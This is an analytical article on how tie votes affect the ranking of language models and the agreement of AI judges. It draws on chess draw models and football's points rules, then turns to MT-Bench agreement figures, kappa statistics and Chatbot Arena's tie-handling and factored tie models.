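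Giving each player a personal draw margin also changed the ratings. Boris Spassky, world champion from 1969 to 1972, had the greatest ability to force a draw of the famous players the study plotted, and he was rated higher when everyone shared one margin. A shared margin treats a draw with a strong opponent as evidence of general skill, while a personal margin can attribute part of it to a talent for drawing. Model A's 40 ties with the baseline raise the same problem, and the answer there also depended on whether all models shared one tie parameter.

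Glickman examined 19,453 master tournament games from 1995 to 2007, all between players rated within 200 points of each other. About 39% were draws. At a given rating gap, the odds of a draw rose with the players' average rating, particularly among the strongest. Glickman thinks a likely reason is that strong players make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralising each other's plans.

He then fitted a tie model to 24,888 games from the US Open, a tournament that attracts players of very different strengths. Without White's advantage, the fitted formula gives a 24% chance of a draw between two players rated 1500, 28% between two rated about 1850, and 34% between two rated about 2200. (The paper prints 48.9% for the 1850 pair, but that calculation leaves the players' strength out of the terms for a win.) Forcing the draw parameter to be the same at every level worsened the fit by 731 points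 on a standard criterion, where analysts usually consider a difference of two or three meaningful.

The problem is greatest in correspondence chess, where players take days over a move and the best players draw almost all their games. ICCF (2025), the sport's international federation, describes a rating system that gives wins, draws and losses separate probabilities and makes draws more likely between strong players. As a result, a strong player's rating change depends less on the opponent's rating than a weak player's does.

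White also has an advantage from moving first. In the US Open games, Glickman estimated that White wins 54.5% of decisive games between equal players of average strength. This is equivalent to a little over 30 Elo points, close to the 30 points that his Glicko-Boost system gives White based on other games. FIDE's formula does not account for colour, so a draw between equally rated players leaves both ratings unchanged, even though Black has done slightly better than expected. With a 30-point adjustment and K at 20, White would lose about 0.9 points from the draw.

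The same kind of term can represent a judge's position bias in a tie model. White's advantage produces real wins, but position bias is an error, because an answer does not improve when the judge reads it first. Tournament organisers can give each player White about half the time, but they can't replay a game with the colours reversed and everything else unchanged. A researcher can show a judge the same two answers in both orders and see whether the verdict changes.

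### Football's three-point rule

Football leagues state the value of a draw in their points rules. Under the old rule, a win earned two points and a draw one, so a draw was worth half a win. English football raised a win to three points in 1981, which reduced a draw to a third of a win. According to *A time-dependent scoring system for soccer leagues* (2018), all the main leagues and championships have used three points for a win since 1995.

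Here is an invented example of two teams after a 38-match season:

| Team | Wins | Draws | Losses | Points at 2 for a win | Points at 3 for a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 16 | 14 | 8 | 46 | 62 |
| Q | 19 | 6 | 13 | 44 | 63 |

P finishes ahead under the old rule and Q under the new one. If a draw is worth c wins, the teams are level when 16 + 14c = 19 + 6c, or c = 3/8. The reform lowered c from 1/2 to 1/3, past that point. Dropping the draws would instead have favored P, which won 67% of its decisive matches to Q's 59%. Reducing the value of draws can therefore hurt a team that would benefit from dropping them.

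Leagues adopted the rule to encourage attacking play, and researchers disagree about whether it worked. *Encouraging offensive play* (2025) reviews the evidence. In 2009, Dilger and Geyer compared German league matches with cup matches and found that the share of draws fell significantly. Hon and Parinduri looked for an abrupt change in Germany's top division when the rule took effect and found no evidence that decisive matches or goals increased. Another study concluded that the share of draws in the German league fluctuates too much to isolate the rule's effect. In a 2013 theoretical model by Dewenter and Namini, the rule can make play more defensive if home advantage is strong enough.

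*Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points* (2023) estimates which points values best fit the results. The best-fitting value of a draw was close to zero in the two-point era and a fifth of a win in the three-point era. The paper cautions that no one can find the right values just by observing matches, because the points rule in force affects the results. Ice hockey has also used points to influence play. *Tournament design* (2024) recounts that North America's National Hockey League began awarding a point for an overtime defeat in 1999 so that fewer overtime games would end in ties. The review warns that such changes can have unintended consequences.

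These reactions make it risky to recalculate an old league table under a new rule, because P might not have settled for 14 draws if a win had been worth three points. The risk is smaller with votes on language models. The models have already answered and the judges have already voted, so an analyst who recounts the ties need not ask how either would have behaved under another rule. Over a longer period, however, developers who train models to climb a leaderboard could respond to its scoring rule much as football clubs might.

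### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

Tang and colleagues, who also tested these rating systems on arena votes, question whether a vote between two models should be treated as a chess game. Chess players try to frustrate each other's moves, while language models on Chatbot Arena answer separately, without seeing each other's responses. So a model can't force a tie by defending well, as Spassky could, although it may tie often if its answers resemble its opponents'.

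Ties between models also differ from chess draws in how they are decided. The rules of chess make stalemate a draw, whereas a tie between two answers is one judge's report, and another judge might pick a winner. A drawn game earns each player half a point for a result they both achieved, but when a judge reports a tie because they are undecided, the half win each model receives may not reflect anything it did.

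Chess also has no equivalent of a both-bad vote. When two beginners blunder, one of them usually still wins, which helps to explain why draws are less common at low levels. If analysts merge both-bad votes with ties, tie rates could be high among weak models that fail together as well as among strong models that succeed together. Glickman's formula could not describe that pattern, because at a fixed rating gap its draw rate can only rise or only fall as average strength increases.

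Finally, standard chess games all begin from the same position, but every prompt sets a different task. An arena vote is more like a game that starts from a random position, sometimes with only the two kings on the board. Neither player can win from there, so a draw is no evidence of their relative strength, but the higher-rated player would still lose Elo points each time. To avoid this, the federation would have to record each game's starting position, just as a model leaderboard would have to account for the prompt.

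## MT-Bench: agreement with and without ties

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the best-known measurement of how often judges agree. They tested whether an AI judge could stand in for human ones and found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, though only when ties were dropped. The finding helped AI judges gain acceptance.

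MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In one, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models from early 2023 answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight labellers, mostly graduate students whom the paper counts as experts, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. AI models, including GPT-4, also judged the pairs. These models are long out of date, so the results are not a guide to current judges.

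People and AI judges worked from nearly the same instructions, which were to weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail. The criteria did not include harm, and Zheng and colleagues say that the paper "largely neglects safety". The instructions differed on ties. The voting page included advice to use the tie button "sparsely", while GPT-4's prompt offered a tie without such advice.

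To counter position bias, the researchers showed each pair of answers to the AI judge in both orders. They recorded a win only if the judge preferred the same answer both times, and a tie otherwise. A GPT-4 tie in this study can therefore mean either that GPT-4 called the answers tied or that its verdicts differed between the two orders.

The paper then measures agreement in two ways. Setup S1 keeps every comparison and treats a tie as a third possible verdict. It also counts a verdict as a tie if it changes when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. Setup S2 keeps only the comparisons in which both judges picked a winner.

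| Verdicts compared | Turn | Agreement under S1 | Agreement under S2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | First | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 |
| GPT-4 and a human | Second | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| Two humans | First | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| Two humans | Second | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |

Only the S2 column supports the "over 80% agreement" reported in the paper's abstract. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post introducing the benchmark, uses the same words, and neither sentence mentions ties.

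### The comparisons that S2 leaves out

The published counts can be used to calculate agreement in the excluded comparisons. On first turns, GPT-4 and a human gave the same verdict in 66% of 1,343 comparisons, or about 886. Both picked a winner in 859, and they picked the same one in about 730. In the other 484, at least one of them declared a tie. They agreed in about 156 of these, or 32%, by both declaring a tie.

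Two humans agreed no better about ties. At least one declared a tie in 242 of 721 comparisons, and both did in about 66 of those 242, or 27%. So people mostly agree about which answer is better, but they agree much less about whether two answers are tied.

Labellers declared a tie in 308 of their 1,442 votes on those 242 comparisons, or about 21%, despite being asked to do so sparingly. From the same counts, GPT-4's tie rate is about 26% if verdicts that changed with the order of the answers count as ties.

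GPT-4 agrees with humans 85% of the time, while two humans agree with each other 81% of the time, but this doesn't mean GPT-4 is a better judge than a person. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is a third, but an AI judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. An AI judge that sides with the majority will therefore have a higher agreement rate than the people in that majority.

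Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a fairer comparison and use MT-Bench as one of their ten datasets. They leave out one person at a time and check, for each item, whether the AI judge or that person agrees better with everyone else. The AI judge passes if it does well enough against at least half of the people, with an allowance for its lower cost. On nine of the ten datasets, at least one AI judge passed with at least one of the prompts.

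The paper also gives an upper limit for any judge, which is the agreement between individual labellers and the majority vote on the same question. On first turns, this limit is 81% under S1 and 90% under S2. It is generous because each labeller's own vote helps form the majority. GPT-4 is 15 points below it under S1 and 5 points below under S2, so how close GPT-4 had come to human consensus in 2023 depends on how ties are handled.

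### Correcting for chance

S1 and S2 percentages are not directly comparable, because guessing earns more under S2. The paper puts the agreement between two random judges at 33% with three possible verdicts and 50% with two. A standard correction subtracts the chance level and divides by the most that a judge could gain over it:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. For GPT-4 and humans it is (0.66 − 0.33)/0.67, or about 0.49, under S1, and (0.85 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.70, under S2. For two humans the figures are about 0.45 and 0.62. The correction hardly changes the gap between S1 and S2, so easier guessing under S2 is not the whole reason for its higher percentages. Judges also agree least on the comparisons that S2 leaves out.

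Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for this purpose, has the same formula but a different chance level. It uses the rates at which the two judges actually gave each verdict, rather than assuming that all verdicts are equally common. If one judge declares a tie 21% of the time and the other 26%, they would both declare one by chance in 0.21 × 0.26, or about 5%, of comparisons. Adding the corresponding products for the other two verdicts gives the chance level, which is about 35% with the tie rates worked out above and wins split evenly between the first and second answer. Kappa is then 0.48, almost the same as the result of the simple correction.

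Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict dominates. Suppose two judges compare a strong model with a weak one, each prefers the strong model 90% of the time, and they agree on 85% of comparisons. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so kappa is only 0.17. *AdversaBench* (2026), which tests models with hostile prompts, warns of this effect, known since 1990 as the paradox of high agreement and low kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason, because one label dominates its validation data by design. It instead reports PABAK, which for two labels corrects for chance agreement fixed at 50%.

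Kappa for pairwise judgments also depends on whether the analyst records the winner by name or by position. If the analyst shuffles the order of the answers in the last example and records each verdict as "first" or "second", both labels become equally common. Chance agreement then falls to 50% and kappa rises from 0.17 to 0.70, although the judges' verdicts are the same.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe an extreme case in *Reliability without Validity*. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, normally loads with the better answer first. The correct label is then always "first", so the agreement expected by chance equals the agreement observed, and every judge has a kappa of zero. When the positions were shuffled, the study's 21 judges had kappas from 0.62 to 0.90. A kappa for pairwise judgments is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the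 analyst labelled the answers.

### How dropping ties hides differences between judges

On MT-Bench's first turns, Zheng and colleagues also tested Claude and a second GPT-4 method that scored each answer separately from 1 to 10, with the higher score winning. Under S2, all three methods agreed with humans 85% of the time. Under S1, GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time when it compared answers side by side and 60% when it scored them separately, while Claude agreed 54% of the time. The three 85% figures are based on 859, 739 and 648 comparisons.

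The paper's sample of about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes shows the same pattern with GPT-3.5 added. The middle columns of the table split every 1,000 comparisons by outcome. These figures come from the published percentages and counts, and each could be off by up to about eight because of rounding.

| Judge | S1 | Same winner | Opposite winners | Both tie | Only one ties | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
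| GPT-4 | 64% | 552 | 82 | 88 | 278 | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 425 | 87 | 115 | 373 | 83% |
| Claude | 53% | 405 | 77 | 125 | 393 | 84% |

GPT-4 leads Claude by 11 points under S1 and by 3 under S2. GPT-3.5 and Claude also swap places, but a one-point difference is within the sampling error. S2 uses 1,944 comparisons for GPT-4, 1,567 for GPT-3.5 and 1,475 for Claude. Because all three judges were compared with essentially the same human votes, the different counts must come from the judges' ties. Claude's tie rate works out to about 19 points higher than GPT-4's.

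All three judges contradicted the human about equally often, in roughly 8% of all comparisons, but they differed in how often they picked the same winner as the human. Claude declared more ties than GPT-4, which did little to prevent contradictions. Per 1,000 comparisons, it contradicted the human only about five fewer times than GPT-4 and matched the human's verdict 147 fewer times.

S2 may also be easier for an indecisive judge. Zheng and colleagues found that, among decisive judgments, GPT-4's agreement with humans rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The judges tended to reverse their verdicts mostly on close pairs, so S2 leaves their hardest comparisons out of their scores.

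There is still a good case for S2. It measures whether a judge is right when it picks a winner, which is what matters to someone who will act only on clear verdicts and send the rest to a person. It also avoids penalising an AI judge for disagreeing about ties, which people rarely agree on either. Zheng and colleagues read their own results this way, noting that GPT-4 gave many more decisive judgments but that the other models did well whenever they gave one.

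S1 also penalizes a judge for failing to pick a winner. If a judge always prefers the answer it sees first, the both-orders rule turns all its verdicts into ties. That leaves S2 with nothing to measure, while the judge's S1 score equals the human tie rate, which on MT-Bench would be about 21%, well below chance. But S1 is also flawed, because it treats a tie as no better than picking the wrong winner and gives full credit when an order-inconsistent verdict happens to coincide with a person's considered tie.

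The better measure depends partly on how the analyst will handle ties. If the ranking drops them, S2 covers the verdicts that remain, but it doesn't show how few there may be. If the ranking uses the half-win rule, the judge's ties bring the models' scores closer together, so a measure of the judge's quality should include them.

An appendix to the paper shows how including or excluding ties can affect a practical recommendation. The researchers trained Vicuna-13B, a small open model, to act as a judge using 20,000 arena votes. Without ties, it agreed with humans 85.5% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4, and they concluded that it could become a cheap replacement. With ties, the figures were 56.8% for Vicuna-13B and 64% for GPT-4.

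### Later analyses of the same votes

LMSYS (2023) released 3,300 of the expert votes, along with code for computing agreement. From these, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, took the 761 comparisons with at least two human votes and kept ties as a middle label between the two possible winners. GPT-4 matched the majority human vote in 67.1% of them, close to the 67% and 68% that Zheng and colleagues found for the two turns under S1. Qwen 3, the best of three newer open models, reached 71.9%.

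The same study reports a human accuracy of 82.7%. Haldar and Hockenmaier kept the ties and compared people with the majority vote, so this figure should be compared with the 81% to 83% agreement between individual labellers and the majority under S1, not with the similar 81% agreement between two humans under S2.

Haldar and Hockenmaier prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Their version counts confusing a win with a tie as a smaller disagreement than confusing a win with a loss. This avoids S1's equal penalty for both without discarding any votes. Alpha was 0.478 among humans, 0.396 between GPT-4 and humans, and 0.426 for Qwen 3, all far below the 0.8 that researchers usually regard as good agreement. They attribute the difference between alpha and accuracy to chance. Some of it probably arises because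 people are compared with a majority that includes their own votes, which raises their accuracy. Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of comparisons.

The largest re-analysis is the 2026 study by Norman and colleagues, which collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. The judges ranged from older models such as GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with built-in reasoning off or minimal. On MT-Bench, the judges' raw agreement with humans was between 79% and 85%, leaving out ties. Kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51. Norman and colleagues call the difference of 34 to 41 points "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

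Correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large. With three equally common verdicts, 85% agreement corresponds to a corrected value of 0.78, far above the 0.48 the paper reports with it. The most likely explanation is that the raw figure excludes ties and kappa includes them. If so, by the same calculation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.51 means that it agreed with humans on about 67% of all comparisons. Restoring the ties would then account for about 17 points of its drop from 85% to 0.51, and correcting for chance would account for about 16. The results on RewardBench, where every pair has a winner, support this explanation. Gemini's raw agreement there is 95.6% and its kappa is 0.90, close to the 0.91 expected when chance agreement is 50%.

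Read this way, the 2026 figures are similar to those of 2023. The implied agreement with ties runs from 58% to 67% for the 2026 judges, and GPT-4 had 66% in 2023. The comparison is approximate because the newer judges saw each pair in only one order for this test, but judges have clearly improved in other ways. On JudgeBench, where the correct answer is a matter of fact, the same 21 judges had kappas from 0.27 to 0.88. On MT-Bench, they have to predict human votes instead, and people agree with each other on only about two-thirds of those.

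Researchers also disagree about what "without ties" means. Norman and colleagues say they follow the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues, but they remove only the comparisons that the human called a tie. They count the judge as wrong if it declares a tie where the human chose a winner. Zheng and colleagues removed the judge's ties as well, as the different vote counts for the three Arena judges show. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of AI systems for emotional support, follows the 2023 definition and reports both kinds of agreement between its AI judges. The three pairs of judges agreed on 66%, 71% and 76% of comparisons with ties, and on 82%, 86% and 91% without them.

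## Chatbot Arena: the half-win rule and its alternatives

MT-Bench's labellers compared six models so that researchers could measure how well judges agree. Chatbot Arena's votes are used to compute a public ranking, so the rule for ties can affect which of two models ranks higher.

### From four buttons to one score

Visitors can cast four kinds of vote, but the Bradley-Terry formula covers only the two that name a winner, not "tie" or "both are bad". The 2024 paper from LMSYS records each vote as a number between 0 and 1, where 0 is a win for one model and 1 is a win for the other. It works through the two-outcome case and notes that the method extends to ties. Recording a tie as 0.5 amounts to the half-win rule. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes this rule as Chatbot Arena's method and tests it against several alternatives.

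The half-win rule is documented for 2023 and 2024, but Arena's own posts do not establish which rule it uses in 2026, or whether it treats both-bad votes the same way as ties. In a post on extending its model, Arena defines every outcome as 0 or 1, so an analyst who uses the formula must first turn each tie into wins and losses or drop it. Arena's post on how it displays ranks starts from finished scores and gives no rule for tie votes.

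The second post does give Arena's exact rule for reporting ties between whole models. Each model has a unique rank and a "rank spread" based on the confidence intervals around the scores, and Arena considers two models tied if their spreads overlap. The spread starts at the model's best possible rank, which is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. It ends at the worst possible rank, which is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. For example, if three models have intervals of 1494–1506, 1486–1498 and 1475–1485, the first two each have a spread of 1 to 2 and are tied, while the third can only be third.

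Two models can tie in this sense without a single tie vote, for example if they split 1,000 decisive votes evenly. Conversely, if two models tie on 9,000 of 10,000 prompts and one of them wins the other 1,000, the winner scores 55% under the half-win rule. Its lead of 35 Elo points is far larger than the uncertainty from 10,000 votes, so Arena would rank it higher even though voters usually saw no difference.

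### When both answers are bad

If an analyst counts both-bad votes as ties, two useless or harmful answers earn the same credit as two excellent ones. Suppose models C and D each face the same baseline on separate sets of 100 prompts, and each wins 30 and loses 30. On C's other 40 prompts, both answers are excellent and voters press "tie". On D's other 40, both answers fail and voters press "both are bad". C and D each score 50%, whether the analyst applies the half-win rule or drops the ties. Their scores would also be equal if every tie counted as a loss, or every tie as a success. D may have drawn harder prompts, but an analyst who has merged the two kinds of vote can't see that the models' results differ.

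A half-win also draws the scores of two unequal models together when both fail, although neither gave the visitor anything worth having.

Counting a both-bad vote as a loss for each model, as Stanford AIMS Lab's coding of the data does, lowers both models' scores in a simple average, where D's score falls from 50% to 30%. In a Bradley-Terry fit, however, one model's loss is always the other's win, so a loss for each has the same effect as a win for each. The vote would then pull the two models' scores together twice as strongly as a half-win tie, without lowering both relative to the rest of the leaderboard.

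A leaderboard could instead publish each model's both-bad rate beside its score. It would have to adjust that rate for opponent strength, because a model usually paired with strong opponents will rarely be in a matchup where both answers are bad.

Even a separate rate for "both are bad" votes would be weak evidence about safety. A visitor might choose that option because both models refused a harmless request, because both complied with a harmful one, or because both got a sum wrong. Unsafe requests are also a small part of the traffic. OpenAI's moderation tool, which LMSYS used to screen conversations, flagged 3% of requests.

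RedTeam Arena, an Arena project closer to safety testing, ranks models, target phrases and players together. It uses Arena's extended model, which treats every outcome as a win or a loss and so has no category for ties. The published tie shares for Chatbot Arena come from votes on general preference, so they do not measure how often two models were equally unsafe.

### Why reported tie shares differ

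Published figures for Arena's tie rate range from about a fifth to over a third. Ameli and colleagues report 20.4% for 1,374,996 comparisons, as of September 2024. The conference slides for the same work, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025), give "over a third", which agrees with the 30–40% that Tang and colleagues found in three public datasets.

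Neither the paper nor the slides explain the discrepancy, but the lower figure may leave out "both are bad" votes. The 20.4% share is about 280,000 ties. Adding 267,000 "both are bad" votes would raise the combined share to a third of the enlarged total, which would mean that visitors choose "both are bad" about one time in six. The dataset could be missing that many votes, since the paper reports that the site gathered more than two million in its first year.

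Filtering and sampling can also change the share of ties. LMSYS removed conversations that contained the name of a model or its developer. It also paired models of similar strength more often than others, because their order was more uncertain. In both standard tie models, a tie is most likely between models of equal strength, so a release with a higher proportion of closely matched pairs will have a higher tie rate even if visitors vote the same way.

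The choice of rule matters more when ties are more common. Dropping ties enlarges margins by about a quarter if the tie rate is 20.4% in every pair, and by half if it is one third.

### A tie parameter for each pair of models

Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 statistical models to the same 1.37 million votes, which covered 129 language models and 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs. Six of the fits used the Bradley-Terry model, three counting ties as half-wins and three leaving them out. Twelve used Rao and Kupper's model and twelve used Davidson's. The fits in each family differed in their number of tie parameters and in whether they included covariance terms, which allow for two language models doing well or badly on the same prompts.

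With one tie parameter for all pairs, the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models gave tie frequencies that were off by more than 10% according to the paper, and by 10–20% according to the slides. Using a separate parameter for every pair would add 3,455 parameters, many of which would mostly reflect chance because their pairs have few votes.

The paper's "factored tie model" is a compromise that builds each pair's tie parameter from numbers attached to the two language models. Let η be the logarithm of the tie parameter, so that a higher η means more ties. In the simplest version, each language model has two numbers, g and φ. For models A and B,

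η = (g of A × φ of B) + (g of B × φ of A)

The software estimates the g values from the votes, while the φ values are constants fixed in advance. The formula lets a model tie often with one equally strong opponent and rarely with another. Suppose A has a g of 1 and a φ of 0.3, and B has a g of 0.4 and a φ of 0.5. Then η is 1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.62. In Rao and Kupper's model, this gives A and B a 30% chance of a tie if they are equally strong. If a third model has a g of 0.1 and a φ of 0.2, its η with A is 0.23, and the chance of a tie between equals is 11%.

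The larger versions give every language model 10 or 20 such pairs of numbers, called factors, and add up all the products. For 129 models, this requires 1,290 or 2,580 tie parameters. Ameli and colleagues considered multiplying the two models' contributions instead of adding them, but rejected this because a low value for one model would suppress its tie rate with every opponent.

The φ values come from a cosine formula that uses only a language model's position in the dataset's list, so they contain no information about the language model itself. Because of this formula, the single-factor version cannot give every pair the same η, so it does not include the original one-parameter model as a special case, as a more flexible model normally would. With Rao and Kupper's formulas, it fitted the votes slightly worse than the original, despite having 128 more parameters.

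In Davidson's model, the factored versions also fall between the two simple rules, because a single shared tie parameter corresponds to counting ties as half-wins and a separate parameter for each pair corresponds to dropping ties.

### How much better the factored model predicts ties

The table shows the typical error, in votes, in the predicted number of ties for a pair. This is a root-mean-square error that gives more weight to heavily compared pairs. The "fitted" columns use the same data for fitting and testing. For the "held-out" columns, Ameli and colleagues fitted the models to 90% of the data and tested them on the rest. None of these fits includes covariance terms.

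| Tie parameters | Rao-Kupper, fitted | Rao-Kupper, held-out | Davidson, fitted | Davidson, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original model) | 103.5 | 67.4 | 109.8 | 70.0 |
| 129 (1 factor) | 99.2 | 74.3 | 90.1 | 42.7 |
| 1,290 (10 factors) | 23.1 | 32.1 | 25.7 | 31.4 |
| 2,580 (20 factors) | 16.8 | 66.4 | 17.2 | 73.4 |

With 20 factors, the error on the fitted data falls to about a sixth of its original size. On held-out data, the same version does hardly any better than a single parameter, and slightly worse in Davidson's case, so much of the apparent improvement came from fitting noise. The version with 10 factors is more useful because it cuts the held-out error by about half.

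The paper claims a much larger gain, of "two orders of magnitude", which appears to refer to each language model's overall tie rate against all its opponents. A fit can match this overall rate closely while missing many individual pairs, because an overestimate for one opponent cancels an underestimate for another. The errors in the table better show how accurately a fit predicts the tie rate between two particular models.

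The improvement is smaller still for individual votes. Log loss measures how improbable the actual votes were under a fit, so lower values are better. With Rao and Kupper's formulas, moving from one tie parameter to 20 factors reduced the average log loss per vote from 1.0095 to 1.0050, less than half a percent. Knowing which two models are competing doesn't help much in predicting whether a visitor will press "tie" on a given prompt.

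Log loss also can't show whether it is better to count ties as half-wins or drop them. The Bradley-Terry fit had a log loss of 0.635 without ties and 0.655 with half-wins, compared with 0.693 for predicting every vote as a coin toss. But a tie counted as half a win and half a loss adds at least 0.693 whatever the prediction, so including ties automatically raises the average. The error in predicted wins was smaller with half-wins, at about 30 votes per pair compared with 35 without ties, probably partly because half-wins vary less than wins and losses. Each fit is evaluated on a different set of results, so neither measure shows which ranking is more accurate.

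### What happened to the ranks

Ameli and colleagues compared the 30 rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Across all 30 fits, tau was between 0.96 and 1.

The half-win and dropped-tie fits are both among the 30, so their correlation is at least 0.96. At a correlation of 0.96, the two fits order 2% of pairs differently, or about 165 of the 8,256 pairs among 129 language models. Language models could move by at most two or three places on average. The actual difference is probably smaller, because the paper's clustering puts these two fits in the same group of similar rankings.

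The top language models kept their places in all 12 rankings that the paper plots, while those lower down moved more. Their scores may be closer together, in which case a small change in method is enough to reorder them.

A rough calculation suggests why the tie rule had so little effect. If one language model's overall tie rate is 10% below the average of 20.4% and another's is 10% above it, which is about the error of the single-parameter models, their tie rates are 18.4% and 22.4%. Their shares of decisive judgments are then 81.6% and 77.6%. If both lead the same opponents, dropping ties can reverse their order only if their half-win margins are within about 5% of each other. In the example of models A and B, the tie rates were 40% and 5%, so dropping ties could reverse their order even if their margins differed by much more. Arena models meet many opponents on many kinds of prompt, which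 averages out much of the variation in their tie rates.

The clustering in the slides by Stoica and colleagues, which places fits with similar rankings next to each other, is also consistent with the algebra. The half-win fit is next to Davidson's model with one tie parameter, and the dropped-tie fit is next to Davidson's model with 20 factors.

Covariance terms changed the ranks more than tie parameters did. With these terms, the fit divides each score difference by the amount that it typically varies:

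z = (score of A − score of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance)

It then uses z in the formula for the chance of winning. If A's score is 0.5 higher and each model has a variance of 1, A wins 59% of decisive judgments if the scores vary independently. With a covariance of 0.9, A wins 75%, because both models tend to score low on the same prompts and A's small advantage shows up more consistently. A high covariance is one way to express the earlier suggestion that A's answers might resemble the baseline's.

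When Ameli and colleagues grouped the rankings by similarity, the main division was between fits with and without covariance terms, so these terms changed the order more than the tie rule did. There was no clear evidence that the new order was better. Adding three covariance factors lowered the half-win fit's error on held-out wins from 27.4 to 27.1 votes per pair but raised the dropped-tie fit's error from 30.0 to 30.4.

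These results come from one set of votes on language models released by September 2024. The tie rule had little effect on the overall ranking at that time, but changing it might still reverse the order of two models with close scores and unusual tie rates.

### Two refits with AI judges

Two studies from 2026 examine tie rules in rankings based on AI judges. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* ranks 20 language models on MT-Bench, with GPT-5 and a smaller open model, M-Prometheus-14B, as judges. It uses a Bradley-Terry fit that counts a tie as half a win for each model for its main results, and Davidson's model as a robustness check.

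This check cannot detect whether the tie rule changes the ranking, because the study compares all 190 pairs on the same prompts, and the two fits always give the same ranking on such a balanced schedule. Refitting without the ties would be a more demanding test.

Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, carried out that test. Their model is a Bradley-Terry model in which each judge has a sensitivity, γ, that multiplies the difference between two scores:

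P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γd))

In one pool of eight judges, the estimates of γ ranged from 0.05 to 3.5. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, the most sensitive of these judges prefers A 85% of the time, while the least sensitive prefers A only slightly more than half the time. The fit gives less weight to judges with a low γ.

The researchers first counted each tie as half a win and then refitted the model without the ties. The rankings did not change on three public datasets: MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena and UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers with quality ratings. The Chatbot Arena data supplied only the prompts and answers, and AI judges gave the verdicts, so the result does not test the human votes behind the public leaderboard.

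Xu and colleagues also collected 36,000 comparisons of 45 newer language models, using 18 AI judges. Dropping the ties made two pairs of models swap places. The scores in each pair had differed by only 0.001, with confidence intervals about 0.14 wide, so the original order was close to arbitrary. Without the ties, the average interval widened from 0.185 to 0.195, roughly what one would expect from losing a tenth of the verdicts. This suggests that these judges declared fewer ties than Arena's visitors do, which would give the tie rule less effect on the results.

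Fitting a separate sensitivity γ for each judge may also have made the ranking less dependent on the tie rule. Suppose a cautious judge declares a tie on 60% of a pair's prompts and picks the stronger model on 90% of the others. Under the half-win rule, the stronger model scores 66% with this judge, which implies a low sensitivity. Without the ties it scores 90%, which implies a sensitivity more than three times as high. The change in γ can account for much of the difference, so the language models' scores need not move as much. With separate sensitivities, however, the half-win rule can reduce the influence of an accurate but cautious judge.

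Like the covariance terms, giving each judge its own sensitivity, rather than the same one for all, had more effect than how ties were handled. On the Chatbot Arena data, it moved GPT-4 from third to first. The rank correlation with a Bradley-Terry ranking from human votes rose from 0.970 to 0.996.

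## What kinds of prompts produce ties in arena votes

Tang and colleagues ran two experiments to test their view that most arena ties come from the prompt. One tested whether ratings predict votes better when calculated without ties. The other looked at which prompts end in ties.

### Predicting votes with and without the ties

The votes came from three public Arena datasets: 106,000 on 55 text models, 24,000 on 13 search agents and 30,000 on 17 models that read images. Tang and colleagues ran each dataset in time order through Elo, TrueSkill, Glicko-2 and an online form of Bradley-Terry, which updates scores after every vote. Each system predicted the outcome of each vote from its current ratings, then used the result to update them.

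In the experimental version, a tie left the two ratings unchanged instead of moving them closer together. The test still included ties, so the system had to predict them.

TrueSkill can already predict ties. For the other systems, the researchers added a draw margin, so that a system predicts a tie if the two models' chances of winning differ by no more than the margin. With a margin of 0.2, it would predict a tie at 55% to 45% and a winner at 65% to 35%. The researchers used the first 5% of votes to choose the margin that worked best with tie updates, then tested on the rest. They kept the same margin for the version without tie updates, which if anything favoured the usual practice of updating ratings on ties.

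Ignoring ties also means learning from fewer votes. To control for this, a third version skipped the same number of updates, chosen at random from both ties and decisive votes. The table gives the average relative change in accuracy.

| Rating system | Random updates skipped | Tie updates skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | −0.1% | +3.0% |
| Bradley-Terry | −0.1% | +1.1% |
| Glicko-2 | −0.1% | +0.7% |
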